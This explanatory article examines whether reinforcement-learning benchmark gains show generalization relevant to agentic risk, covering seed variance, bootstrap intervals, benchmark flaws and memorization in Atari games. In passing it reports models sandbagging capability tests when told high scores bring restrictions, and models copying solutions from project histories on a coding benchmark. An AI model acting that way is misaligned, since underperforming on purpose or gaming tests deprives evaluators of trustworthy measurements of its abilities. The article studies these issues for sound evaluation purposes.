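# Do reinforcement learning benchmark gains show the generalization that matters for agentic risk?

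## Reinforcement learning, benchmarks and the inference from a score to a risk

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn more reward. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. They report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of games, problems or tasks marked in a fixed way. Companies, governments and safety researchers then infer from these scores what AI systems could do elsewhere, including what harm they could do. A score is direct evidence only about the test, so how far the inference holds depends on generalization, meaning whether what a system learned in one setting still works in new ones.

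### The loop of observation, action and reward

In a hypothetical game, a courier starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. A parcel lies somewhere on the grid, some squares are walls, and there is a door in one edge. At each step, the agent (the program controlling the courier) receives an observation (a picture of the grid) and chooses an action (up, down, left or right). It then receives a reward of 10 if the courier has just carried the parcel through the door, and 0 otherwise. This loop repeats until the courier delivers the parcel or runs out of time. The grid, its rules and its rewards make up the environment. Each arrangement of walls, parcel and door is a level.

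The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action. It is usually a neural network, and researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The return is the total reward from an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first move, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a delivery on the sixth move gives a return of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, and one on the twelfth gives 10 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3.1. Training is a search for the policy with the highest average return.

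The agent has to find out which moves are good by trial and error. At first it moves at random and occasionally delivers a parcel by luck. The simplest training methods then raise the probability of every action in the episodes that went better than average and lower it in the ones that went worse. After enough episodes, the agent mostly makes useful moves. But this procedure doesn't distinguish a policy that has learned to find routes from one that has learned "right, right, up" for the single level it practises on. Both get the same return on that level, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting RL scores.

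### Three kinds of RL benchmark

Reinforcement learning benchmarks used to be games or simulated robots, and the network started from random weights and learned everything inside the environment. Old Atari games were the standard choice. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of this work tests a policy on exactly the environment it trained on, whereas other branches of machine learning normally keep training and test data apart. One response was Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built it because they could not tell whether agents in the older games were learning a relevant skill or roughly memorizing a path.

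A second kind of benchmark consists of maths and programming questions for language models. These models have already learned from enormous amounts of text before RL begins. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the result is the reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats RL on single answers as a "degenerate" case of the loop, since the episode ends after the model's first response to the prompt. The benchmark score is normally the share of questions the model gets right.

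The third kind puts the language model back into a full loop, where it takes many steps towards a goal while seeing only part of its surroundings. It works through a harness, software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent must repair reported faults in real software projects, and passes if its repair satisfies a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should). On τ-bench, it deals with customers, such as those of an airline, under rules about tickets and refunds.

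These differences affect what we can infer from a gain. A Procgen network starts untrained, so all its ability comes from training on the game, and researchers know exactly which levels it trained on. A language model's earlier training data may have included the test questions or discussions of them. When a new model outperforms an old one on agent tasks, RL may be the cause, but the developer may also have changed the training text, the model size or the harness. Outsiders can seldom separate these causes because companies usually disclose little about how they train their most advanced models, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

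### Agentic risk

Agentic risk is the risk of serious harm from AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and names four properties that increase it. A system is more agentic the more it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so, affect the world without a human in between, behave as if it had an objective, and make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. A system that produces a finished literature review from only a topic has more of all four properties than a search engine, which leaves a person to pick and read the papers. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, uses the same properties. Fewer than 10% of the systems in it had a reported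 external safety evaluation, which probably helps to explain why people rely so heavily on benchmark scores.

How an agent handles unfamiliar settings matters for two kinds of risk. The first is accidents, which an agent causes when it handles such settings badly. Bengio and colleagues list failure on unfamiliar inputs among the documented reliability problems of AI systems, and note that an agent's failures can do more damage because people have fewer chances to step in. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This risk comes from agents that handle novelty well, because such an agent would have to get past obstacles that people were putting in its way at the time, and it could hardly have practised on those.

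Evaluators also cannot run the dangerous case to see what happens. They have to infer behavior in untested situations from safer tests, so any estimate of the risk contains an assumption about generalization, whether or not they state it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. Even a perfect test of ability would therefore answer only part of the question. A benchmark gain can be evidence about capability and, if the test is designed for it, about propensity, but opportunity depends on the access and permissions people grant.

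### Four premises between the score and the risk

Psychologists have long had a name for the general problem, construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. When the score is an RL gain and the claim concerns agentic risk, the inference needs four premises:

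1. The gain is real, so that a repeat of the experiment would show it again.
2. The gain reflects skill and not memory of the environment.
3. The skill transfers to environments that were absent from training.
4. What transfers is the ability, or the goal, that raises concern.

Each can fail while the others hold, and the courier game is enough to show how.

Suppose a team trains an old algorithm and a new one, once each, and tests both on a hundred fresh levels. The old one delivers 57 parcels and the new one 62. The team then trains each algorithm ten more times, changing only the random starting weights, and both sets of results range from 50 to 66 with the same average. These agents can find routes, they would find them in other games, and that ability may be worth worrying about, but the new algorithm is no better at it than the old one. Readers of benchmark papers often cannot rule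 out that a reported gain is due to chance in this way. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

Suppose an agent delivers in 60 of its 100 practice levels by finding routes, and can also find routes in other games. Another week of training on those levels raises the figure to 90, and the rise appears in every repeat. On fresh levels the agent still delivers only 60 times in 100, because the extra 30 deliveries come from stored routes. Its route-finding skill still transfers, but the extra training did not improve it.

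A better agent also reaches 90 on new levels, so stored routes cannot explain its score. When the team moves it to a game that shows the same sort of building from the courier's position on the floor instead of from above, it does no better than an untrained agent. The ability to find a way through unknown territory would matter in a system loose on a computer network, but this agent has that ability only when it sees the territory from above.

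For the last premise, let a language model play the courier game in text. Before training it loses a third of its games by typing commands that the game does not accept. RL cures the habit, and scores rise in the courier game and also in twenty other text games that the model never trained on. So the gain is repeatable, owes nothing to memory, and transfers widely. But what has transferred is careful typing, and the model plans no further ahead than it did before. (Safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks, are concerned with other abilities.)

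The fourth premise includes goals because an agent can also keep its skill in a new setting but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Bengio and colleagues cite an agent that trained where a coin always lay in the same spot. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A benchmark that counts coins would give this failure the same score as a loss of skill, although the agent can still navigate equally well.

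The inference needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each add up quickly. An assessor who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a premise is false, that removes one reason to think the system is dangerous, but the system may still be dangerous.

### A ladder of tests, from near to far

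Tests vary in how much their tasks differ from those the agent was trained on. The table lists five levels of difference, with examples from the courier game and from a language-model agent that repairs software.

| Test | What changes | Courier game | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | Nothing | The practised grid | A fault it repaired in training |
| New level of the same game | The layout | Walls, parcel and door in new places | A new fault of a familiar kind |
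| Altered rules | How the environment responds | Slippery floors, or a door that needs a key | Familiar work with commands that behave differently |
| New environment | Observations, actions and aim | A sailing game seen from the deck | Running a company's accounts |
| Real work | All of these, with unclear aims and lasting consequences | A delivery robot in a busy hospital | Months of maintaining software that people depend on |

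The first three rows roughly match the cases that Kirk and colleagues distinguish: training and testing on identical environments, on different levels from the same distribution, and on levels from different distributions. The generalization gap is the drop in average score from practised levels to new levels of the same game. Repeating a test on the same level can show only that a gain is real. Testing on new levels helps separate skill from memory, but only tests with altered rules and new environments can show transfer.

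Distance is not a single quantity. Kirk and colleagues argue that generalization is a class of problems, and that a method which improves it in some settings could harm it in others. A claim that an agent "generalizes" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the settings. Their survey covers only zero-shot tests, in which the agent gets no further training in the new setting. That is a strict standard for a deployed language-model agent, which may be able to read the manual, try something, see an error message and try again.

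Fewer than 10% of the language model benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, and benchmark scores can miss problems that appear in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on developers' usual benchmarks stayed about the same.

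### Errors in both directions

So far the worry has mostly been that scores overstate an agent's ability, and sometimes they clearly do. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined the airline part of τ-bench, which includes some impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. The correct response to these is to leave the booking alone, so an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, passed 35%.

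A weak benchmark can also hide real ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected working fixes. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, that rate does not describe the whole benchmark, but it does imply that at least 16% of all the problems were faulty in this way. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the remaining 19.1% may have been due to faulty tests, and the apparent slowdown in progress near the top may have had little to do with the models.

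The same benchmark can overstate some of a model's abilities and understate others. On SWE-Bench Pro, which was intended to replace an earlier benchmark, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI then reviewed SWE-Bench Pro and found tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. It also reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories instead of solving the tasks. If the 80.3% and the 30% describe the same set of tasks, then tasks that models passed but OpenAI considers broken make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Overstatement and understatement might cancel out in the total score, but the total alone can't show whether they do.

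A model can also score below its ability even when the test is sound. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models did worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. This is called sandbagging. A low score is reassuring only after someone has checked that the tasks were solvable and the model was performing at its best.

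## Random seeds, interval estimates and whether a gain is real

In the courier game, a new algorithm beat an old one by five parcels, but the lead vanished when the team trained both again. Published gains could also vanish on retraining, because chance enters RL training at many points. A random number generator sets the network's starting weights, selects the moves an agent tries while exploring, and often determines how the environment responds. The seed is the number that starts the generator, so researchers can train again with other seeds to find out how much of a result was luck.

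The effect of early luck also grows during training, because an agent produces its own training data. A courier that finds the door early by chance gets better at reaching it, and so has more deliveries to learn from. The same network with a worse start may keep walking into walls and have few deliveries to learn from.

### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm, TRPO, to train a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms. A t-test estimated that chance alone would produce so large a difference 0.16% of the time, even though the groups differed only in their seeds.

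Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the experiment shows that a misleading split is possible but not how common one is. Five runs was still high for the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Scores can also depend on which version of an algorithm's code is used. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of TRPO's code on HalfCheetah, with the same size of network, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Fixing the seed does not make a result repeatable either. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because the graphics chips that do the arithmetic are not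 fully deterministic. Even if a run were perfectly repeatable, its score would still partly reflect chance.

### A hundred runs of five Atari algorithms

In their main experiment, Agarwal and colleagues measured how far this luck had distorted results on Atari 100k, a popular benchmark that gives an agent only two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. Researchers scale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, and usually report the median across games. Most published results came from three or five runs.

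The team trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game. With one variant and some extra checks, this came to 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of processor time. They could then simulate a study with only a few runs by drawing a few of the 100 at random, computing the median, and repeating this 100,000 times.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians need nearer 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that folk wisdom held to be enough. Even with 100 runs in each set, the medians of two sets of runs of the same algorithm, SPR, could still differ by 20%. Detecting a true improvement of 25% took 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% took 100. Noise also hid real gains. SPR's lead over another algorithm, DER, was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more.

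The ranking of two agents, CURL and DER, depended on how researchers recorded the scores. CURL's developers evaluated it ten times during training and reported the highest result, whereas the usual practice is to report performance at the end. CURL was better than DER in the published figures. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the way CURL had been scored, DER's result was far above CURL's published one, and their own runs strongly favored DER.

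Reporting the highest of several evaluation scores overstates an agent's performance. If ten evaluations of an unchanging agent scatter around its true score in a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. (The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average.) Anyone who picks the best of several saved versions of a language model and reports the score used to pick it makes the same mistake.

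The problem extends to Procgen, the suite with randomly generated levels. Agarwal and colleagues took pairs of algorithms where the developers of one had claimed to improve on the other, and estimated the probability that the supposedly better algorithm would outperform the other on a randomly chosen game. For several pairs the probability was only 50 to 70%, and for one it was 40 to 50%. Even with excellent held-out levels, a benchmark's rankings can be largely due to luck.

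### Computing an interval estimate

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range in place of a single figure, and computing it with a method called the stratified bootstrap. The idea is to treat the runs in hand as a stand-in for all the runs that could have happened. Here is how it works for a hypothetical algorithm with three runs on each of two games:

1. Collect the scores. Game A gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and game B gives 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The mean of all six is 0.55.
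2. Draw three scores at random from game A, putting each one back before the next draw, and do the same for game B. One draw might be 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, 0.5, 0.6.
3. Compute the mean of the new set, here 0.48.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repeats.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest runs from 0.38 to 0.72, which is the 95% interval.

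The method is called "stratified" because in step 2 each game contributes exactly three scores to every draw, so no draw can consist mostly of the easy game. If many teams repeated the experiment, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true mean. With three runs the intervals are too narrow, because redrawing observed scores can't produce one lower than the worst already seen. On Atari 100k, about ten runs per game were enough to bring the share of intervals containing the true mean close to 95%.

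The same procedure works for other summaries, and the choice of summary matters. Suppose an algorithm's sorted scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 6.0.

- The mean is 8.4 ÷ 8, or 1.05.
- The median is halfway between the two middle scores, 0.3 and 0.4, so it is 0.35.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter and averages the rest. That leaves 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, whose mean is also 0.35.

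On the human scale, a mean of 1.05 makes the agent look slightly better than a person, although seven of the eight scores are below human level. The median and the IQM are both 0.35, but if the 0.5 rises to 0.8, the median stays the same while the IQM rises to 0.425. The IQM's intervals on Atari 100k were much narrower than the median's because the IQM uses the middle half of the scores, not just the middle one or two.

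The IQM is less suited to questions of risk because it discards the 6.0. An agent that is mediocre at most things and far better than people at one may be dangerous because of that one. The IQM is a good way to check whether a general gain is real, but finding an isolated strength requires looking at the separate scores.

### How many runs are enough

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how often bootstrap intervals miss the true average. They ran each pairing of eight standard algorithms and 14 small, classic environments about 334,000 times, enough to estimate its true average almost exactly. From these runs they drew 1,000 simulated experiments of each size, from 10 seeds up to 1,000, and counted how often the intervals missed. A 95% method should miss at most 5% of the time. Meeting that standard took 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how they weighted the environments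 in the overall score. They advise against relying on bootstrap intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

That is much stricter than the ten runs that sufficed on Atari 100k, probably partly because Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time. A trustworthy interval can still be too wide to be useful. At 100 seeds, their intervals were 0.15 to 0.18 wide on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless one algorithm was best everywhere.

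Jordan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should not be the only evidence for a strong claim. They give two reasons. First, few people have the computing power for hundreds of runs when one run takes hours. Second, even with unlimited computing power, a benchmark can show which algorithm did better but not why. They want more controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. Of 144 empirical RL papers at a major 2022 conference, 131 used benchmarks and 51 included such experiments.

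Jordan and colleagues' own example is a small maze of four rooms. They asked whether exploration methods improve an agent's policy everywhere or only in the places it visits often, and found that restarting the agent in rarely visited places improved the policy over more of the maze. Unlike a higher score alone, this finding gives some reason to expect the method to help in other environments with hard-to-reach places. The result may not hold for a large neural network, and they accept that the network's own limits need separate experiments.

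Faster simulators make it practical to run more seeds. For *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated robot tasks with safety limits and trained eight algorithms on each task with 20 seeds. With two seeds, the interval around the average score extended about 90% of that score in either direction. This distance fell to about 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and shrank slowly after that.

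Those figures are averages over tasks, and results on individual tasks could mislead. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, the half-width stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time (0.9³), and the researchers will see a small spread and miss the failures.

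Running more seeds also can't reveal unequal tuning. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting, three algorithms that had scored between 25 and 34 on a block-pushing task rose to about 81 and overtook one that had been ahead of them. A hundred seeds at the old setting would have made the estimates more precise but still given the wrong ranking.

### Thirty questions and a language model

A language model's score also varies by chance after training, because the model normally chooses its words partly at random and can solve a problem on one run but fail it on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on the same maths tests 20 times each. Scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 percentage points each, varied by up to about 15 points when only the evaluation seed changed.

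Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across all three tests. The upper figure must be too high for AIME, because if a model's answers to the 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. In their main results, the standard deviation on AIME is mostly between 3 and 8 points, which is still as large as many reported gains. The same model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

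They then re-tested models that other teams had improved with RL, using the same software throughout and ten repeats on the small tests. They also added AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. Scores fell sharply on AIME 2025, which is harder, and the models did worse on it even before this RL training. Hochlehnert and colleagues took the fall as a sign that RL had overfitted, meaning it had tuned the models too closely to familiar problems, but comparing the gains from RL is fairer than comparing the scores. The table gives those gains, in percentage points, for some of the models they tested.

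| Model after RL | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| II-Thought | DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |

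With ten repeats, a gain of less than 4 or 5 points is hard to distinguish from sampling noise, so the first two models may not have improved at all, even though Open-RS1's developers reported strong gains for their models. DeepScaleR's score fell by 6.7 points between the two tests, but its starting model's score fell by 6.4, so DeepScaleR kept almost all of its gain over that model. LIMR's result is troubling because its ten-point gain on the old test, which is well outside sampling noise, disappeared on the new test.

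Under identical conditions, some of the RL gains disappeared, some held up on both tests, and at least one was repeatable on one test but absent from the other, so the gains were not all noise. The models were small and dated from 2024 and 2025, so these results are a poor guide to how much RL improves the largest models.

### Noise from training, from sampling and from the choice of tasks

Much confusion about seeds arises because "another seed" can mean either testing a finished model again or training a new one, and the two experiments answer different questions.

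| Source of noise | What changes between repeats | How to reduce it | Claim it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The finished model | Train again with new seeds | One training method is better than another |
| Sampling | The answers of one finished model | Repeat the test | This model scores 60% on this test |
| Choice of tasks | The questions or environments | Use more of them | This model would score about 60% on other tasks of the same kind |

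Results from game-playing agents also have sampling noise. *Let's Play Again* (2019) argues for measuring the variability of a single trained Atari agent separately from the variability between training runs.

The results from AIME 2024 are enough to compare sampling with the choice of questions. The 1.5B DeepSeek model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between repeats. Let pᵢ be the probability that it solves question i. If the answers are independent, the total variance splits into two parts:

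0.287 × 0.713 = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) + (variance of pᵢ)

The left side of the equation is 0.205. The first term on the right is sampling noise, estimated from the repeats as 30 × 0.048², or 0.069. The second term, which measures how much the model's success rate varies between questions, is therefore 0.136. Even without sampling noise, the model's average on a fresh set of 30 similar questions would vary with a standard deviation of √(0.136/30), or 6.7 points. Averaging ten repeats cuts the sampling noise from 4.8 points to 1.5 but does not reduce this variation between question sets.

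When two models are tested on the same questions, much of the luck in which questions were chosen affects both scores, so it distorts the comparison less than it distorts either score. But a gain can vary from question to question, and then a different set of questions would give a different gain. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions, while the same version scored 55.6% on 500.

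When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider. Inferences about agentic risk always concern tasks outside the benchmark, so they need intervals computed this way, by resampling environments as well as runs. An interval over seeds alone can be very narrow without showing whether a gain extends to those tasks.

### The seed-count formula

For noise from training, Verma gives a standard formula for the number of runs that each of two methods needs:

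n ≈ 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between training runs and Δ is the true gain. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 95% significance test, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing that test when the gain is real.

The difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To pass the test, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 of these standard deviations. For 80% of experiments to pass, the true gain Δ must be another 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, so Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives the formula.

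With a standard deviation of 5 points and a true gain of 2 points, n is 2 × 25 × 7.84 / 4 = 98, or 98.1 with less rounded values of z₁ and z₂, so each method needs 99 runs. Detecting a gain of 3 points takes 44 runs per method, and a gain of 5 points takes 16. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. By this standard, a two-point improvement from one run of each method is almost no evidence of a real gain.

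The result depends heavily on σ, though, and the 5-point figure comes from one set of experiments by Verma. Several other 2026 papers report much smaller values. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the average over six maths tests had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.6 points across three training seeds, and a new method gained 1.9 to 2.4 points with every seed. *WinDOM* (2026) isolates training noise especially well, because its three RL runs started from the same model and were tested with no randomness in the answers. The runs trained the model to locate items on a computer screen, and their scores were within 0.9 points of one another on all three benchmarks. By the same formula, one run per method is enough to detect a two-point gain when σ is 0.5.

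Averaging over several tests explains part of the difference. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.9 points for two models' average scores, but 5.1 and 2.0 points for the same models on AIME alone. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of a standard method averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 over six tests, while their scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. So Verma's figure is reasonable for a single 30-question test but much too pessimistic for a broad average.

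Yet a standard deviation from three runs is itself a rough guess. If scores follow a bell curve, an observed value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.26 to 3.1, and at 3.1 a two-point gain would need 38 runs per method. Scores don't always follow a bell curve, either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three trainings of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. Two scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. (The training may not have been RL, but RL is hardly known for being more stable.)

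A reported gain can also depend on which seed a paper features. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new RL method with a standard one on AIME problems. For single answers, the new method scored 8.6% in the main experiment and the standard method scored 7.6%, but with two other seeds the new method scored slightly lower than the standard one. When the model had 256 attempts at each problem, the new method led by 2.3 to 4.4 points across all three seeds. The paper's appendix gives all of these figures, and without them a reader could not tell which of the two gains depended on the seed.

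### Large gains, and models that developers train once

Someone worried about AI risk could reply that none of this matters much, because danger comes from large changes in what AI systems can do, and seed variance of a few points can't produce those. This seems right for large changes. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), RL raised a small language model's score on school maths problems from 21% to 47% with one seed and from 23% to 50% with another. The difference between the seeds is tiny compared with the gain. The same applies to bigger jumps, such as the one on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, where the best agent scored 2.5% and Anthropic's newest model reached 41.3% about a year later.

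Suppose ten successive papers each claim a gain of 2 points. With a σ of 5, the formula gives 99 runs per method to check any one of them. If the gains are all real, the last method is 20 points better than the original baseline, and detecting a gain of that size takes only about one run of each, though a careful team would do a few more to estimate σ. A field can therefore make rapid overall progress even if many of the individual gains it reports are noise.

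Small differences still matter in some decisions about risk. A company may have promised stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain score, and when a model is close to that score, random variation of a few points can determine whether the safeguards are required. Noise also makes it harder to identify which training methods caused a large gain, and so to predict what more of the same training would do.

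The harder problem is that developers usually train a frontier model only once because of the cost, so nobody can compute a standard deviation across training runs. How much this matters depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know what that model can do, not what other seeds might have produced. Sampling noise and the choice of tasks still add uncertainty, but evaluators can reduce it by repeating tests and adding new ones, which costs far less than training again. If the company picked this version because it scored best, evaluators should also re-test it on fresh questions to remove the advantage that CURL had.

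A claim about the training method, such as "RL on these tasks improves general ability", is different because it predicts how future models will turn out, and one success may have been lucky. Jordan and colleagues suggest a partial solution for when only one full run is feasible, which is to save the agent partway through and train it briefly from that copy under different settings. For a language model, researchers would do many short RL runs from the same saved version, with several seeds for each setting. They could then estimate how noisy the next stretch of training is and whether a change of method makes a difference over that stretch. They couldn't rule out that another full run would have gone differently from the start.

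## Memorized moves and shortcuts in fixed games

A gain can appear consistently across a hundred seeds and still come from memorization, as the courier's extra 30 deliveries did. The danger is greatest when agents are tested on the same game they trained on, as they usually were with the Atari console games that made deep RL well known. In 2015, a program called DQN learned to play dozens of these games from the screen image alone and reached human level in many.

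### High scores without looking at the screen

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that almost all of these games are deterministic, meaning that each game starts in the same state and the same moves always have the same result. A list of joystick moves that once scored 7,000 points will score 7,000 again when replayed, even if the player never looks at the screen.

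An algorithm called the Brute does this. It keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried, with the points each one earned. It usually replays the best sequence so far, but occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison that Machado and colleagues cite, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy, "sticky actions", makes the emulator repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one with probability ς, set at 0.25, at each time step. This hardly affects an agent that watches the screen, because its moves usually start on time and it can correct for any that don't. An agent replaying a stored list can't adjust after a delay, so the remaining moves may no longer fit the situation. If the list contains 20 changes of move, all 20 happen on time in only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of games.

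The table gives average scores for the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score on every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%, so DQN was not replaying a memorized list of moves.

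Some researchers had instead started each game with a random number of do-nothing moves. Machado and colleagues rejected this because the game is still deterministic afterwards, and methods like the Brute still do well. They also rejected replacing some moves with random ones because that would penalize skilled agents too. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid.

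### Stored sequence, shortcut or skill

Sticky actions rule out only the crudest kind of memorization. An agent can still rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not part of the intended skill. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the intended skill is to watch the ball and move the paddle to meet it. But the game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is by looking at the opponent.

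A high Pong score could come from a memorized sequence of moves, from this shortcut or from skill at the game. Two changes to the game would distinguish between these explanations.

| Source of the score | Some moves repeat at random | The opponent's paddle becomes invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sequence | Score collapses | No effect |
| Shortcut | Little effect | Score collapses |
| Intended skill | Little effect | Little effect |

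In an intermediate case, an agent in Ms. Pac-Man could learn a good move for every corridor of one maze. It would cope with sticky actions because it chooses each move based on its position, but those moves wouldn't carry over to a new maze.

### The randomized-reward test

Another way to study memorization is to give the agent something that it can only memorize. With image classifiers, researchers do this by training on random labels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to RL, which has rewards instead of labels. Their test works like this:

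1. Divide the possible states of the environment into equal bins. They used three.
2. Select each bin with probability p. For each selected bin, draw a multiplier β at random between −1 and 1, and multiply every reward in that bin by it.
3. Keep these multipliers fixed for one starting state, but draw new ones for every other starting state.
4. Train one agent from a single starting state and another from 100, then score both by the original rewards.

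The multiplier is 1 for an unselected bin and averages 0 for a selected one. Over many starting states, it therefore averages (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0, or 1 − p. An agent with 100 starting states can still detect the original reward despite the noise unless p is 1, but an agent with only one starting state cannot tell the false rewards from the true ones, because both are perfectly consistent.

The results on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, fit this. Agents with one starting state learned the false rewards, while those with 100 learned the true reward until p reached 1, when their performance collapsed. Results were similar on Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball at a target. Zhang and colleagues note that Cartpole is a lenient test, since an agent that finds any positive reward will try to keep the pole up for longer, and so will also score well on the original rewards.

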